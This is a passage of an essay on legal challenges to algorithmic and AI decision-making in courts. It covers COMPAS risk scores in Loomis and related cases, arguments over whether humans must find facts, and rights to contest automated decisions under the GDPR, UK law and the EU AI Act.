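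The court pointed out that Judge Horne had seen no more than Loomis had, which *Privatizing Sentencing* identifies as part of the reason Loomis lost. This answers the complaint in *Gardner*, because nobody was showing the judge a document hidden from the defence. It answers the complaint about accuracy less convincingly, since it means that Horne was weighing evidence without any way to tell how strong it was. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect Loomis's due process rights. In 2017, a federal judge in Texas was more receptive to a similar complaint from Houston teachers who challenged secret scores of their performance.

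Loomis therefore had what many people want for those who lose before a machine. A human heard his objections, made the decision and gave reasons, and a higher court reviewed them. But an appeal to a human is limited by the information the human has, and the judges had no more access to the score's method than Loomis did, so none of this tested the score.

Secrecy was also avoidable. The Justice Department pointed out that Ohio, Indiana and Missouri had developed risk tools whose variables and weights were public. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests performed as well as COMPAS. If a published formula this simple performs equally well, a court can insist on one that a defendant can read without losing accuracy.

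### Whether a risk score is a finding of fact

The one real dispute about past facts in *Loomis* was whether Loomis had been driving when the shots were fired, and COMPAS had no part in settling it. Horne decided against him, explaining that Loomis's account did not fit the facts and the prosecution's did. Horne had warned that he would treat the shooting as a serious aggravating factor, so this finding may have hurt Loomis more than the scores did. Loomis also appealed that part of the decision and lost, but he at least knew what Horne had concluded and why.

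A risk score combines several kinds of claim. Loomis's 12 arrests are a fact about the past. The claim that people with similar records often reoffend is also factual, but it is about a group, and good data could show it to be false. The claim that Loomis himself is a high risk is a prediction. Nothing he does later can refute that prediction, because a group in which most people reoffend will also include some who never do.

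Route Fifty's *We use big data to sentence criminals* (2017), an essay by a researcher in the field, concludes that such tools cannot provide individual assessments, however complicated the algorithm. That is true of judges too. A judge who looks at 12 arrests and expects a thirteenth is also generalising from other defendants, usually from a smaller and less systematic sample. Because a score rests on a generalisation about a group, a defendant who wants to contest it has to challenge that generalisation, and for that he needs the data and the formula.

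In the older cases in which the U.S. Supreme Court had found a due process violation, judges had been wrong about a defendant's criminal record. The Justice Department argued that a flawed statistical model was a different sort of problem, and it treated this difference between facts and methods as a reason for less protection. The problem is different, but it could easily be worse, because a badly built formula affects everyone the state scores with it rather than one defendant.

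An AI fact-finder's decision would be easier to challenge than a risk score in at least one respect. If a machine finds against the contractor in the tile dispute, a human reviewer can check the finding by lifting a tile, without knowing how the machine reached it. A reviewer has no comparable way to check whether Loomis should score eight out of ten for risk. A human appeal is therefore likely to be more useful against a machine's finding about the past than against a risk score, provided the evidence still exists.

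### The dispute over COMPAS's accuracy and bias

Early studies of COMPAS reached different conclusions about whether it worked. As the Wisconsin court recounted, researchers reporting to California's prison department in 2007 found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A second California study, in 2010, found it reliable. The general scale scored 0.70, the conventional standard, on a measure where random guessing would score 0.5, but the violence scale scored below that standard. New York's study found COMPAS's accuracy satisfactory.

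In May 2016, between the hearing in *Loomis* and the decision, the investigative newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of racial differences in COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis, replying that a given score meant much the same for both races, because roughly six in ten defendants rated medium or high risk reoffended whether they were black or white.

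Both claims can be true. Suppose a tool scores two groups of 100 people. In the first group 50 will reoffend, and the tool flags 50 people, of whom 30 do. In the second only 25 will reoffend, and it flags 25 people, of whom 15 do. In each group, 60% of the people flagged reoffend. But the tool wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend, or 40%, and only 10 of the 75 in the second, or about 13%. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that an imperfect tool cannot equalise all of these rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. Choosing which rates to equalise is a question of fairness, and a court cannot make that choice, or review someone else's, without knowing how the tool works.

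Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than ordinary people. They showed online volunteers short descriptions of defendants from the Broward data and asked whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The volunteers' pooled answers were right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65%. A simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well. The volunteers' errors also fell more heavily on black defendants, though the descriptions did not mention race.

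The company, by then called Equivant, objected to the study's statement that COMPAS used up to 137 pieces of information, and said its risk score had only six inputs. An input might combine several answers, but a defendant checking 21 questions in 2013 still could not have known which of them mattered, or how much.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem, 2020) gave a more substantial reply. Dressel and Farid had told their volunteers after each guess whether it was right, which judges seldom find out. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with that feedback, people again matched COMPAS. Without it they did worse, and algorithms also did better than people when both had more detailed information. The 2018 result is therefore weak evidence that human judges predict as well as software, but it is still fairly good evidence that a secret formula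 had little advantage over a simple public one. These findings are a poor guide to the accuracy of current AI, because they concern an old statistical tool and mostly come from one Florida county in 2013 and 2014.

### Other courts on risk scores

Six years before *Loomis*, the Indiana Supreme Court had reached much the same position in *Malenchik v. State*. A man who had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property complained that the judge had counted his risk scores against him. The court held that scores may inform a judge's decision but not replace it, and that they are neither aggravating nor mitigating circumstances. The rule therefore also prevents defendants from using a low score as a mitigating circumstance. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) records that on the same day the court dealt with the case of a man convicted of child molesting, who complained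 that his judge had not counted a relatively low score in his favour.

A Kansas court ruled for the defendant in a case where the risk score had a definite legal effect. John Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat and was due for probation. State law allowed the judge to place him under the stricter of two kinds of supervision only if a questionnaire-based tool rated him at least a moderate risk. It rated him high risk. Walls objected that he had no history of violence or of alcohol or drug problems, and asked to see the questions, his answers and the points for each. The judge gave him only the cover page. In *State v Walls* (2017), decided three days before the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case, the Kansas Court of Appeals threw out the sentence. It held that the refusal had violated due process because Walls could not challenge information on which the law required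 the judge to rely.

Walls won much more than Loomis did, although the ruling is unpublished and so carries less weight as precedent. It is still consistent with *Loomis*, because neither decision gives a defendant the right to see a secret formula. Loomis already had his questions and answers, and the Kansas judges expressly excluded proprietary material, which Walls had not asked for.

Iowa's courts have mostly avoided the constitutional question. Montez Guise pleaded guilty to burglary after kicking down his former girlfriend's door. The prosecution recommended a suspended sentence, but the judge sent him to prison for up to ten years. The background report had one sentence about a risk tool, which had recommended intensive supervision. In *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court declined to decide whether using the tool breached due process, because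 his lawyer had not objected at sentencing. The court resolved two similar cases the same way that week, according to the American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018).

Justice Brent Appel agreed that Guise had objected too late but called his argument "certainly not frivolous". He recalled that for more than a decade the FBI had promoted a method of matching bullets to a particular box, often without telling courts how little a match meant statistically. Iowa already bars evidence of a DNA match unless it comes with the odds of a random match, and Appel suggested that risk scores needed statistical context too. His opinion also shows that a defendant can lose the right to challenge a score if the defence lawyer doesn't know that the tool is open to attack, or doesn't say so before the judge passes sentence.

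Later defendants in Iowa have also lost. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2021) held that state law allows judges to consider risk tools as "pertinent information", and again found that the defendant had raised due process too late. In March 2025 Ryan Allen challenged an input to his assessment, the kind of challenge that *Loomis* left open. He objected that the assessment had counted him as unemployed before prison, although he now had a prison job. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2025) upheld the sentence.

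Canada's highest court went further than any of these American courts, though its case concerned prisons, not sentencing. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess his risk of reoffending and potential for violence, arguing that nobody had shown they were valid for Indigenous people. He won seven to two, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018). The law governing prisons requires the service to take all reasonable steps to keep accurate information about prisoners, so under the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), it must show that its tools work for Indigenous prisoners if it wants to keep using them.

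The Wisconsin and Canadian courts both faced a tool that nobody had properly checked on the people it was scoring. The Wisconsin court required that judges be told this, while the Canadian court required the government to do the checking. Ewert did not need the formulas or have to prove that his own scores were wrong, which would have been close to impossible. As Hill and Wolfe explain, the duty comes from the prison statute and not from Canada's constitutional Charter of Rights, so it doesn't automatically extend to other public bodies. An American legislature could still copy it without waiting for a court to decide what due process requires.

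Courts are still arguing about secret methods, including some used to establish what happened rather than predict what might happen. In March 2026 New Jersey's highest court heard a dispute about how much defendants may learn about the facial recognition software that identified them. An appeals court had ordered extensive disclosure in 2023, but several justices questioned whether the order went too far and seemed ready to limit access to companies' source code, according to Bloomberg Law's *NJ Justices Mull Limit of AI Source Code Disclosure in Discovery* (2026). A facial match is evidence of who was at the scene, so a mistaken match could lead to a false finding of fact. Error rates for photographs like the one in the case would often be more useful to a defendant than source code, and a company could disclose them without revealing its code.

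## The view that a human must find the facts

In *Loomis*, software informed a decision that a human judge made. Some judges and scholars want humans to keep making findings of fact, too. They think a machine may summarise the file or even suggest an answer, but a human must decide what happened. They don't think a right to appeal to a human afterwards makes up for letting a machine decide first.

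### Why an appeal can come too late

The main argument for this view is that appeals courts usually defer to the original findings of fact. Suppose an AI finds that a contractor used too little adhesive, and a human judge reviews that finding with the deference required by *Anderson v. Bessemer City*. If photographs of the work could support either side's account, the judge must uphold the finding, and the contractor loses without any human having decided whether to believe him.

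A legislature could make every appeal a fresh hearing, but that hearing would still come after the AI's decision. By then the customer may have had the floor relaid, and anyone who saw the work will remember it less well. The contractor would also have to know that they could appeal, and file in time.

When an appeal gets only ten minutes, whoever decided the case first has in effect settled the facts. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (Pasquale, 2021) describes *Albathani v. INS* (2003), in which a member of the US immigration appeals board had decided more than fifty cases in a day, at about ten minutes each. Nobody could review the record of a hearing in that time, but a federal court accepted the practice because of the board's caseload. An Australian judge was stricter with a minister who had spent 43 minutes on two cases with more than 700 pages of material.

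### Vos on Article 6 and consent

In his August 2026 lecture in Sydney, Vos relied on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which applies in Britain through the Human Rights Act 1998. Article 6 entitles people to a fair and public hearing, without excessive delay, before an "independent and impartial" tribunal set up by law. Vos thinks an AI can probably never be such a tribunal, though he acknowledges that some disagree. He concludes that courts should not impose a machine's decision on anyone who has not freely given fully informed consent. He sees no objection in principle to competent commercial parties choosing a machine.

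Vos did not explain in Sydney why a machine would fail the test, and the wording of Article 6 does not settle whether it would. Parliament could presumably establish a machine tribunal by law. Impartiality is a weak ground for excluding machines, since Vos himself says humans are biased too. Lack of independence looks like a stronger ground. Briggs points out that a few large companies, mostly American, own the leading AI platforms and owe no loyalty to the UK. A court that rented its fact-finder from one of them would depend on a supplier that could change the model between hearings. If the government built the model itself, the same problem would arise whenever the government was a party to the case.

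Vos (2026) also makes an argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* that doesn't depend on the Convention. He argues that a government may use AI to set someone's pension, but that a final judicial decision is that person's "last chance" to assert their rights. This explains why he treats a court differently from a benefits office or eBay. However, it supports having a human make the final decision, which need not be the first. Someone who loses before an AI and then gets a full hearing before a judge still has that last chance, and Article 6 does not specify the stage at which the independent tribunal must sit. The argument requires a human at the first hearing only if the later one won't reopen the facts.

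Vos is also less strict than some other supporters of human judging, as he expects people to accept machines deciding small disputes at first instance. Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, would let AI manage and summarise large amounts of material but never replace the human judge, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. The official position in England and Wales is close to Sumption's. Under a statement of October 2026, covered in Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may support court work but not replace judicial decision-making.

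A ban on replacing judges with AI does not settle how much AI may help them. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires effective human oversight of AI in the justice system but does not stop machines from advising judges. Vos finds the limit on such help the hardest to set, because AI can produce advice much faster than a judge can check it, and the judge's approval may become a formality.

### Briggs on what the public would accept

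Briggs calls this a "democratic question" to be answered not by judges but by the public, who would have to pay for human judges if machines could do the work more cheaply. He guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a small dispute, such as the one about the second-hand kettle, but would want a human if the case put at risk their liberty, home or access to their children, or could ruin them financially. He expects the line between the two kinds of case to move over time.

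He based this guess on discussions, rather than a survey, during a review of the civil courts ten years ago. It would also be awkward to apply, because financial ruin depends on who is paying. An order to repay $4,000 for the tiles would be a nuisance to a large building firm, but it might bankrupt a contractor who works alone and is already in debt. If a court sorted cases by the amount claimed, an AI would find the facts in both cases.

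Briggs also questions whether a judge who only approves an AI's plan and reviews its draft judgment is giving people the human decision they expect. He wants complete openness about how much AI is assisting judges, since the public cannot choose sensibly without knowing what already happens. He also worries that judges who mostly review drafts will lose their skills. That is a problem for relying on human appeals instead, because appeal judges need to know how to find facts, and judges get most of their practice at first hearings.

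### Pasquale on signing away a hearing

Pasquale argues that in all but the most trivial or routine cases, due process should include a chance to explain one's case, a judgment by a human, an explanation of that judgment, and a right to appeal. He therefore wants a human to make the first decision and the parties to be able to appeal it.

He takes the minimum from *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), a case about students suspended from school for up to ten days. The US Supreme Court held that a student must get notice of the charge and, if they deny it, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to give their side. Pasquale acknowledged in 2021 that, as far as he could tell, no top court had decided whether the listener must be human, but he thinks the requirement is implicit because all the cases involved humans facing other humans. That inference is weak because the judges, like those in *Goldberg*,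 had no non-human alternative to consider. An older rule from *Morgan v. United States*, that whoever hears a case must decide it, supports his view better because it would count against a process in which staff listen to the witnesses and software makes the finding.

Pasquale's main worry is that people will sign these rights away. He imagines a state offering disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let it search their social media accounts. A machine-learning program would then decide whether they were fit for work, with no appeal. Pasquale thinks courts should refuse to accept this arrangement, though a libertarian might see it as a fair exchange between willing parties. Someone who urgently needs money is in a poor position to value a hearing they may need years later, especially if nobody can inspect how the program decides.

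The deal would also hurt people who turned it down. Once most claimants had signed, officials might wonder what the others were hiding, and a fraud-detection system might learn to treat refusal as a sign of fraud. Economists call this unravelling. For example, when enough job applicants put their grades on their CVs, employers begin to assume that anyone who leaves them off has bad grades.

American law gives Pasquale some support. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a government can create an entitlement on the condition that it may take it away without any process. The law is less clear on whether a claimant may give up the process in exchange for something extra. Courts let criminal defendants give up a jury trial for a lighter sentence, and Pasquale treats plea bargaining as a warning. A defendant threatened with a hundred years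 in prison can hardly refuse a prosecutor's offer of five to eight.

Pasquale and Vos therefore disagree about consent, at least partly because they have different people in mind. Vos's clearest example is commercial parties, while Pasquale is thinking of claimants who depend on the state for their income. Vos might well agree that nobody freely consents to the $20 deal. A claimant who must choose between a machine's decision today and a judge's in two years is a harder case for both of them.

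### What a human judge adds

One argument for a human fact-finder is accountability. English judges swear an oath to do justice without fear or favour and must meet professional standards, whereas AI companies, as Briggs puts it, are "just there to make money". If a judge makes an outrageous finding, everyone knows who made it. But a law could also make a named official answer for a machine's findings, and a judge's signature provides little accountability if the judge didn't read the judgment.

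Briggs also thinks humans are better than robots at dispensing mercy. Mercy has little to do with whether the contractor used enough adhesive, though it might affect how long he is given to pay. A court could let a machine make the finding and leave the consequences to a judge. The two would be harder to separate in a family case, where deciding whether a parent neglected a child partly means deciding what anyone could fairly have expected of that parent.

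A less familiar reason is that a judge could one day be in the loser's position. Pasquale takes this from the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A judge may be sued by a builder or lose a benefit, and knows roughly what that would be like. A machine cannot be punished or go hungry. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this matters even if it makes decisions no more accurate, so a more accurate machine would not meet their objection. Their argument will not persuade someone who thinks courts exist mainly to get the facts right, and evidence seems unlikely to settle the disagreement.

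An appeal judge also takes an oath, can show mercy and could end up in the loser's place, so these reasons support having a human somewhere in the process. They support requiring a human at the first hearing when the appeal judge defers to the machine's findings, because then no human decides the facts independently. The case for that requirement is much weaker if the loser can promptly get a fresh hearing before a human.

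### Delay, cost and human error

Requiring a human judge means waiting for one. India's courts had a backlog of more than 50 million cases in September 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas*. Article 6 guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time as well as an independent tribunal, so a state that reserves every decision for humans may still breach it through years of delay. Vos accepts that many people may prefer a machine's decision in minutes, at little or no cost, to a judge's after months or years. A hearing that costs $3,000 is barely worth having for the customer with the cracked tiles.

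Pasquale is suspicious of this argument when it comes from governments that want to save money. He cites an automated system in Michigan that charged more than 40,000 people over unemployment benefits and billed them about five times what they had received. 93% of the charges turned out to be wrong. The system predates generative AI, so its error rate is weak evidence of how often a current model would err, but the case shows how many people a faulty system can affect before anyone corrects it.

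Human judges make mistakes too, and Vos warns lawyers against "illogically holding AI to a different standard". He expects machine decisions to become at least as reliable as human ones. If they become more reliable, insisting on a human will mean accepting more wrong findings. Suppose judges get 12 tile disputes in 100 wrong and a machine gets 8 wrong. Reserving those cases for judges would then mean four more wrong results for households or contractors. Pasquale openly accepts this kind of trade-off. He would not let vulnerable people give up basic rights even if a utilitarian calculation showed that they would be better off. Under Vos's rule, anyone who refused the machine would also face a higher risk of a wrong finding, but he doesn't discuss whether that risk would be worth accepting.

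Senior judges also have a personal stake in the answer. Briggs says openly that he wants judges to remain useful, and that stake is a good reason to leave the decision to the public, as he proposes.

### The rules in Brazil and India

Brazil has made a version of this view binding on its courts. The National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025*, in force since July 2025, allows judges to use generative AI for support but requires them to review what it produces, and no system may replace their final authority. It also bans courts from using AI to recognise emotions from biometric patterns, to judge how plausible someone's testimony is from their behaviour or social status, or to justify a decision by predicting that a person will reoffend.

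Brazilian judges may still use AI to help with the facts. The resolution classes the assessment of evidence as high-risk, so a court must audit any system used for it and publish an assessment of the system's effects. Judges may not use a commercial chatbot to assess evidence. Drafting text for a judgment counts as low-risk, provided the judge supervises and finalises the text. These two categories would be hard to keep apart in the tile dispute. The draft has to state whether the contractor used enough adhesive. Unless the judge has already told the software what to find, the software must assess the photographs to write that sentence.

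India's proposed rules are stricter. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), published as a draft in June, would give judicial officers the exclusive authority to determine "matters of law, fact and justice". No court could reach a finding of fact by algorithm alone. Courts also could not use AI to score a witness's credibility or anyone's risk of reoffending, which would rule out the scores in *Loomis*. Chief justices could relax many of the other rules but not these. The draft has no exception for parties who agree to a machine, so it is less permissive than Vos. (California has a ban of its own for private disputes, on arbitrators delegating their decisions to AI.)

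The draft still encourages courts to use AI in other ways, and they would have to give written reasons for refusing a tool. Officials would have to take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it, but they could skip this if they recorded why, which is a large exception for a court with a heavy caseload. But a judge could not excuse a plainly wrong decision by saying that the AI had made something up or was opaque, and courts would have to tell the parties when AI materially helped to analyse documents. A party harmed by a prohibited use could apply to the court that had used the system.

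Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* recounts that India's company law tribunal and its appeal tribunal both relied on material that an AI had made up. In July 2026, while the draft was open for comment, the country's Supreme Court condemned this reliance and held that AI may serve only "in aid of adjudication". The human members of both tribunals had not kept the invented material out.

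## The view that a machine may decide first if a human hears appeals

Some people think a machine should be able to find the facts in the tile dispute and order the contractor to pay, as long as he can appeal to a person who can change the result. Human judges would then spend their time on the cases that someone still disputes.

How much time judges save when a machine decides first depends on how many people appeal. Suppose a court receives 10,000 small claims a year and each takes a judge half a day, for a total of 5,000 days. If a machine decides first and one loser in ten asks for a fresh hearing, judges need only 500 days. If six in ten appeal, judges need 3,000 days, and the people in those cases go through two procedures instead of one. Chatbots could increase the number of appeals, since they can draft an appeal as easily as a claim. A court that adopts a machine to save money therefore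 has a motive to make appeals hard to bring or quick to dismiss.

### Kaminski and Urban's right to contest

The American law professors Kaminski and Urban (2021) made a detailed case in *The Right to Contest AI* that people should have a right to challenge significant AI decisions about them, whether a government or a company is responsible. They wrote mainly about decisions such as loans and university places, but most of their reasoning also applies to courts.

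Kaminski and Urban see the power to challenge a serious decision as a basic principle of the rule of law, and they rely on reasons legal theorists have long given for due process. One is that a challenge can make a decision more accurate, because the person affected often knows something the decision-maker doesn't. Another is that a chance to object makes a system more legitimate. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, also count Kaminski and Urban among the writers who value a challenge for its own sake, even if it doesn't change the result.

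These reasons can support different rules about which cases may be appealed. If appeals exist only to correct errors, a court could drop them in any type of case where they almost never change the outcome. If they also exist to treat the contractor as someone whose account deserves an answer, the court should hear him even when he will probably lose.

Kaminski and Urban sort rights to contest into four types, using two distinctions. The first is how much the law settles in advance. A "contestation rule" spells out details such as notice, deadlines and how to complain, whereas a "contestation standard" establishes only that people may contest a decision and leaves others to work out how. The second is whether the law also supplies grounds for a challenge. As *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) explains, a procedural right gets someone a review, and a substantive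 right also sets out what would make the decision wrong.

American credit card law sets out both the grounds for a dispute and a detailed procedure for resolving it. The Fair Credit Billing Act lists the billing errors that customers can dispute. Customers have 60 days to write to the card company, which then has at most 90 days to resolve the dispute, and they can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. Europe's "right to be forgotten" sets out grounds but much less procedure. Search engines must remove some results about a person, such as irrelevant or excessive ones, but Google had to design most of the process.

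The contractor in the tile dispute would be safer with a detailed rule. If the law gives him only a right to "contest" the finding, an overstretched court will decide what that means, and it might settle for an online form that nobody reads properly. He has less need for special grounds, because contract law and the standard of proof already determine what would make the finding wrong.

American proposals for regulating AI had mostly relied on audits and assessments of whole systems. Kaminski and Urban want individuals to have a right to contest decisions as well. Suppose auditors check 1,000 tile decisions and find that 920 were correct. That result is useful to the court, but the contractor can't learn from it whether his case is one of the other 80. Auditors also tend to find the problems they thought to test for, and appeals can reveal others. If several contractors who lay slate appeal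 and win, the court may learn that the software misreads photographs of slate. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that individual challenges to government systems can reveal errors that affect many people.

Audits protect people who never appeal, and an individual right to appeal does little for them. People who do appeal may also have difficulty. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) cites a study of content removal by online platforms in which some platforms had no review process, and many of the 230 users who appealed had trouble with the process. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes regularly publishing figures on how appeals change decisions and the rules behind them, which would make it harder for a court or company to keep a review process that changes nothing.

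### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The best-known legal provision of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them.

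Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company that relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. When a law authorises the decision, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person. A court that let a machine decide small claims would almost certainly need such a law, because a defendant has no contract with the court and may well refuse consent. The legislature would then have to decide what the human review involves. The GDPR also protects only individuals, so a contractor who trades as a company could not use Article 22, although his customer could.

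The word "solely" creates a larger gap. If a judge signs the machine's draft, a human has formally made the decision. Metikoš and Van Domselaar observe that the GDPR's right to an explanation, which has the same limit, would apply only to "robot judges", whereas most AI tools for courts are designed to assist human judges.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring agency. A lender had rejected a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it explained its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise neither business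 would have had to answer for the result, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have made a decision.

Loomis was in a similar position, since the judge who sentenced him could not explain the score, though the company could. The SCHUFA test might not have helped him, because the Wisconsin court found that the judge had given the score little or no weight. The test would fit a judge who signs 200 drafts a day much better. Lawyers could argue that such a judge "draws strongly" on the drafts, so the machine's output is already the decision. They would also need to know how often the judge changes a draft. The Court of Justice was dealing with loans, and it is unclear whether it would say the same about a judge.

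Article 22 may change. The European Commission wants to abandon its general ban and make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa. National governments removed that proposal from an early draft of their own position, which the campaign group EDRi welcomed in *The Digital Omnibus*. The governments agreed a final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and must next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

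### Britain's replacement for Article 22

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act drops the general ban for most kinds of personal data, so an organisation may make a significant decision by machine if it tells the person about the decision and lets them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. This is close to the position that a machine may decide first, but the Act is data protection law and gives English courts no new power to hand their cases to machines.

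Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, including health information. An automated decision about a disability claim would therefore face tighter limits than one about tiles, which fits the greater harm a wrong decision about benefits can do.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. This is a better test than whether a human signed it. But ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a future government could weaken the protection without a new Act. The Act also does not specify whether the human who intervenes must consider the evidence afresh or may only check that the software ran properly.

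### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers machine-drafted judgments. It lists as high-risk any AI system that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts, and it covers similar uses in arbitration and other out-of-court procedures. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or override its output. A supplier can avoid these rules if its tool does only narrow procedural or preparatory work and poses no significant risk. A program that summarises the file might be exempt, although omitting the text message about the dishwasher from the summary could easily decide the case.

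None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. That law came into force six days before the original date, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) records. One reason for the delay is that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards suppliers are supposed to follow, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. They had published only one of those standards by then.

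The AI Act is also closer to the view that a human must find the facts. Its preamble states that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that a human must make the final decision. The Act gives people a right to complain to a regulator and to receive an explanation, but no right to a second hearing, which depends on each country's ordinary rules on appeals.

Those ordinary rules cover machine decisions by public agencies. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, compared countries including the United States, China and several in Europe, and found none that exempts such decisions from court review. Some countries bring a human in earlier. In Austria, a person can stop an automated procedure before it finishes and ask for a human assessment. Estonia automates far more, but officials must take over when the software cannot ensure that a decision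 is correct.

Germany allows full automation only where an official would have no room for discretion or assessment. This rule is sensible for tax bills but hard to apply to disputed facts. Whether there was adhesive under half of each tile is not a matter of discretion, but working it out from photographs and text messages may take a lot of judgement.

### Why the loser can't sue the judge

In the United States, a person who thinks a judge let AI decide their case has few options other than an appeal. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself in a family case in Nevada, tried suing the judge. Judge Mari Parlade had denied all five of his motions in a single document as "frivolous" because they lacked a heading that the local rules require. Phillips said the heading was there, just not in capital letters. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, he took this as proof that Parlade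 had relied entirely on AI and had not checked the result.

American judges can't be sued for their judicial acts, even malicious ones. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, Phillips argued that a ruling made wholly by AI was not a judicial act. On 12 August 2026, the federal judge Gloria Navarro rejected this argument and dismissed the case for good. She reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal part of a judge's job and that this one concerned a case before Parlade. Navarro didn't decide whether Parlade had used AI, and Berman (2026) points out in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* that no fact in the decision supports the allegation.

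The ruling does not mean that judges may delegate their decisions to AI. It comes from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts. But other courts will probably agree with it, because it applies a long-standing rule meant to have unhappy litigants appeal to a higher court instead of suing the judge.

An appeal would also suit a complaint like this one better than a lawsuit. Phillips could not easily prove that software had read his motions, but anyone can check whether a motion has the heading. If it does, the finding was wrong, whoever or whatever made it. In a lawsuit, Phillips would have had to establish how Parlade worked, which an appeal court can often ignore. A court that defers to findings of fact can't ignore this entirely, because it defers on the assumption that a judge actually weighed the evidence.

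### Designing the appeal

A right to appeal to a human can take very different forms, depending mainly on whether the law provides a fresh hearing or deferential review. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a similar choice in administrative law between merits review, which covers whether the decision was right, and judicial review, which covers only whether the process was lawful. Judicial review of the tile decision might confirm that the machine had received every document and sent every notice, but not address the adhesive.

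Deference also does the most damage in close cases. Even a well-calibrated machine will be wrong in about 40 of every 100 findings it makes with 60% confidence. In most of those cases a reasonable person could have decided either way, so a deferential reviewer will uphold most of the errors.

Deference also shifts the burden of proof. At a fresh hearing the customer still has to prove her claim, but in a deferential review the contractor has to show that the machine was clearly wrong. If the evidence is evenly balanced, he would win a fresh hearing but lose a review. Some scholars want the organisation that runs the AI to bear the burden of defending its decisions. That works when someone challenges a bank or a benefits office. It doesn't work here, because the court runs the machine, and the customer shouldn't lose her money because the court can't defend its software.

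The loser may be able to appeal as of right or may need permission. Someone who loses a small claim in England needs permission, and usually has to show a real prospect of success. This filters out hopeless appeals, but a person without a lawyer may find it hard to explain what a machine got wrong. If software also screens the applications, some losers will never reach a human. An appeal as of right avoids this but costs more. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) warns that sending every challenge to the courts would overwhelm them, and suggests adapting internal reviews and tribunals as alternatives.

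Fees can have as much effect as the legal test. Suppose the contractor owes $4,000 and thinks he has a 30% chance of winning an appeal. With a $300 fee, refunded if he wins, appealing is worth $990 to him on average (30% of $4,000, less 70% of $300). If he must also pay the customer's $1,500 costs when he loses, appealing loses him $60 on average. He will probably give up, even though nearly one such finding in three is wrong. A modest fee discourages appeals meant only to delay payment, but a rule that the loser pays the other side's costs is hard to justify when no human has yet heard the case.

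Lawmakers also have to decide whether the contractor must pay while his appeal is pending. If he must, the customer may spend the money and be unable to return it. If he doesn't have to, every loser has a reason to appeal. The contractor could pay the $4,000 into court, which would protect both of them, provided he has the money. Benefit claimants can't do anything similar, so for them the main question is whether payments continue until a human has heard the appeal.

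California already allows a generous appeal in small claims cases, which humans decide. A defendant who loses can have a higher court hear the case again from the start, and the judgment is suspended in the meantime. A claimant whose claim fails has no such appeal, which seems fair enough when they chose the small claims court. That rule would be harder to defend if the legislature required everyone to start with a machine, because a claimant who lost would never get a human hearing.

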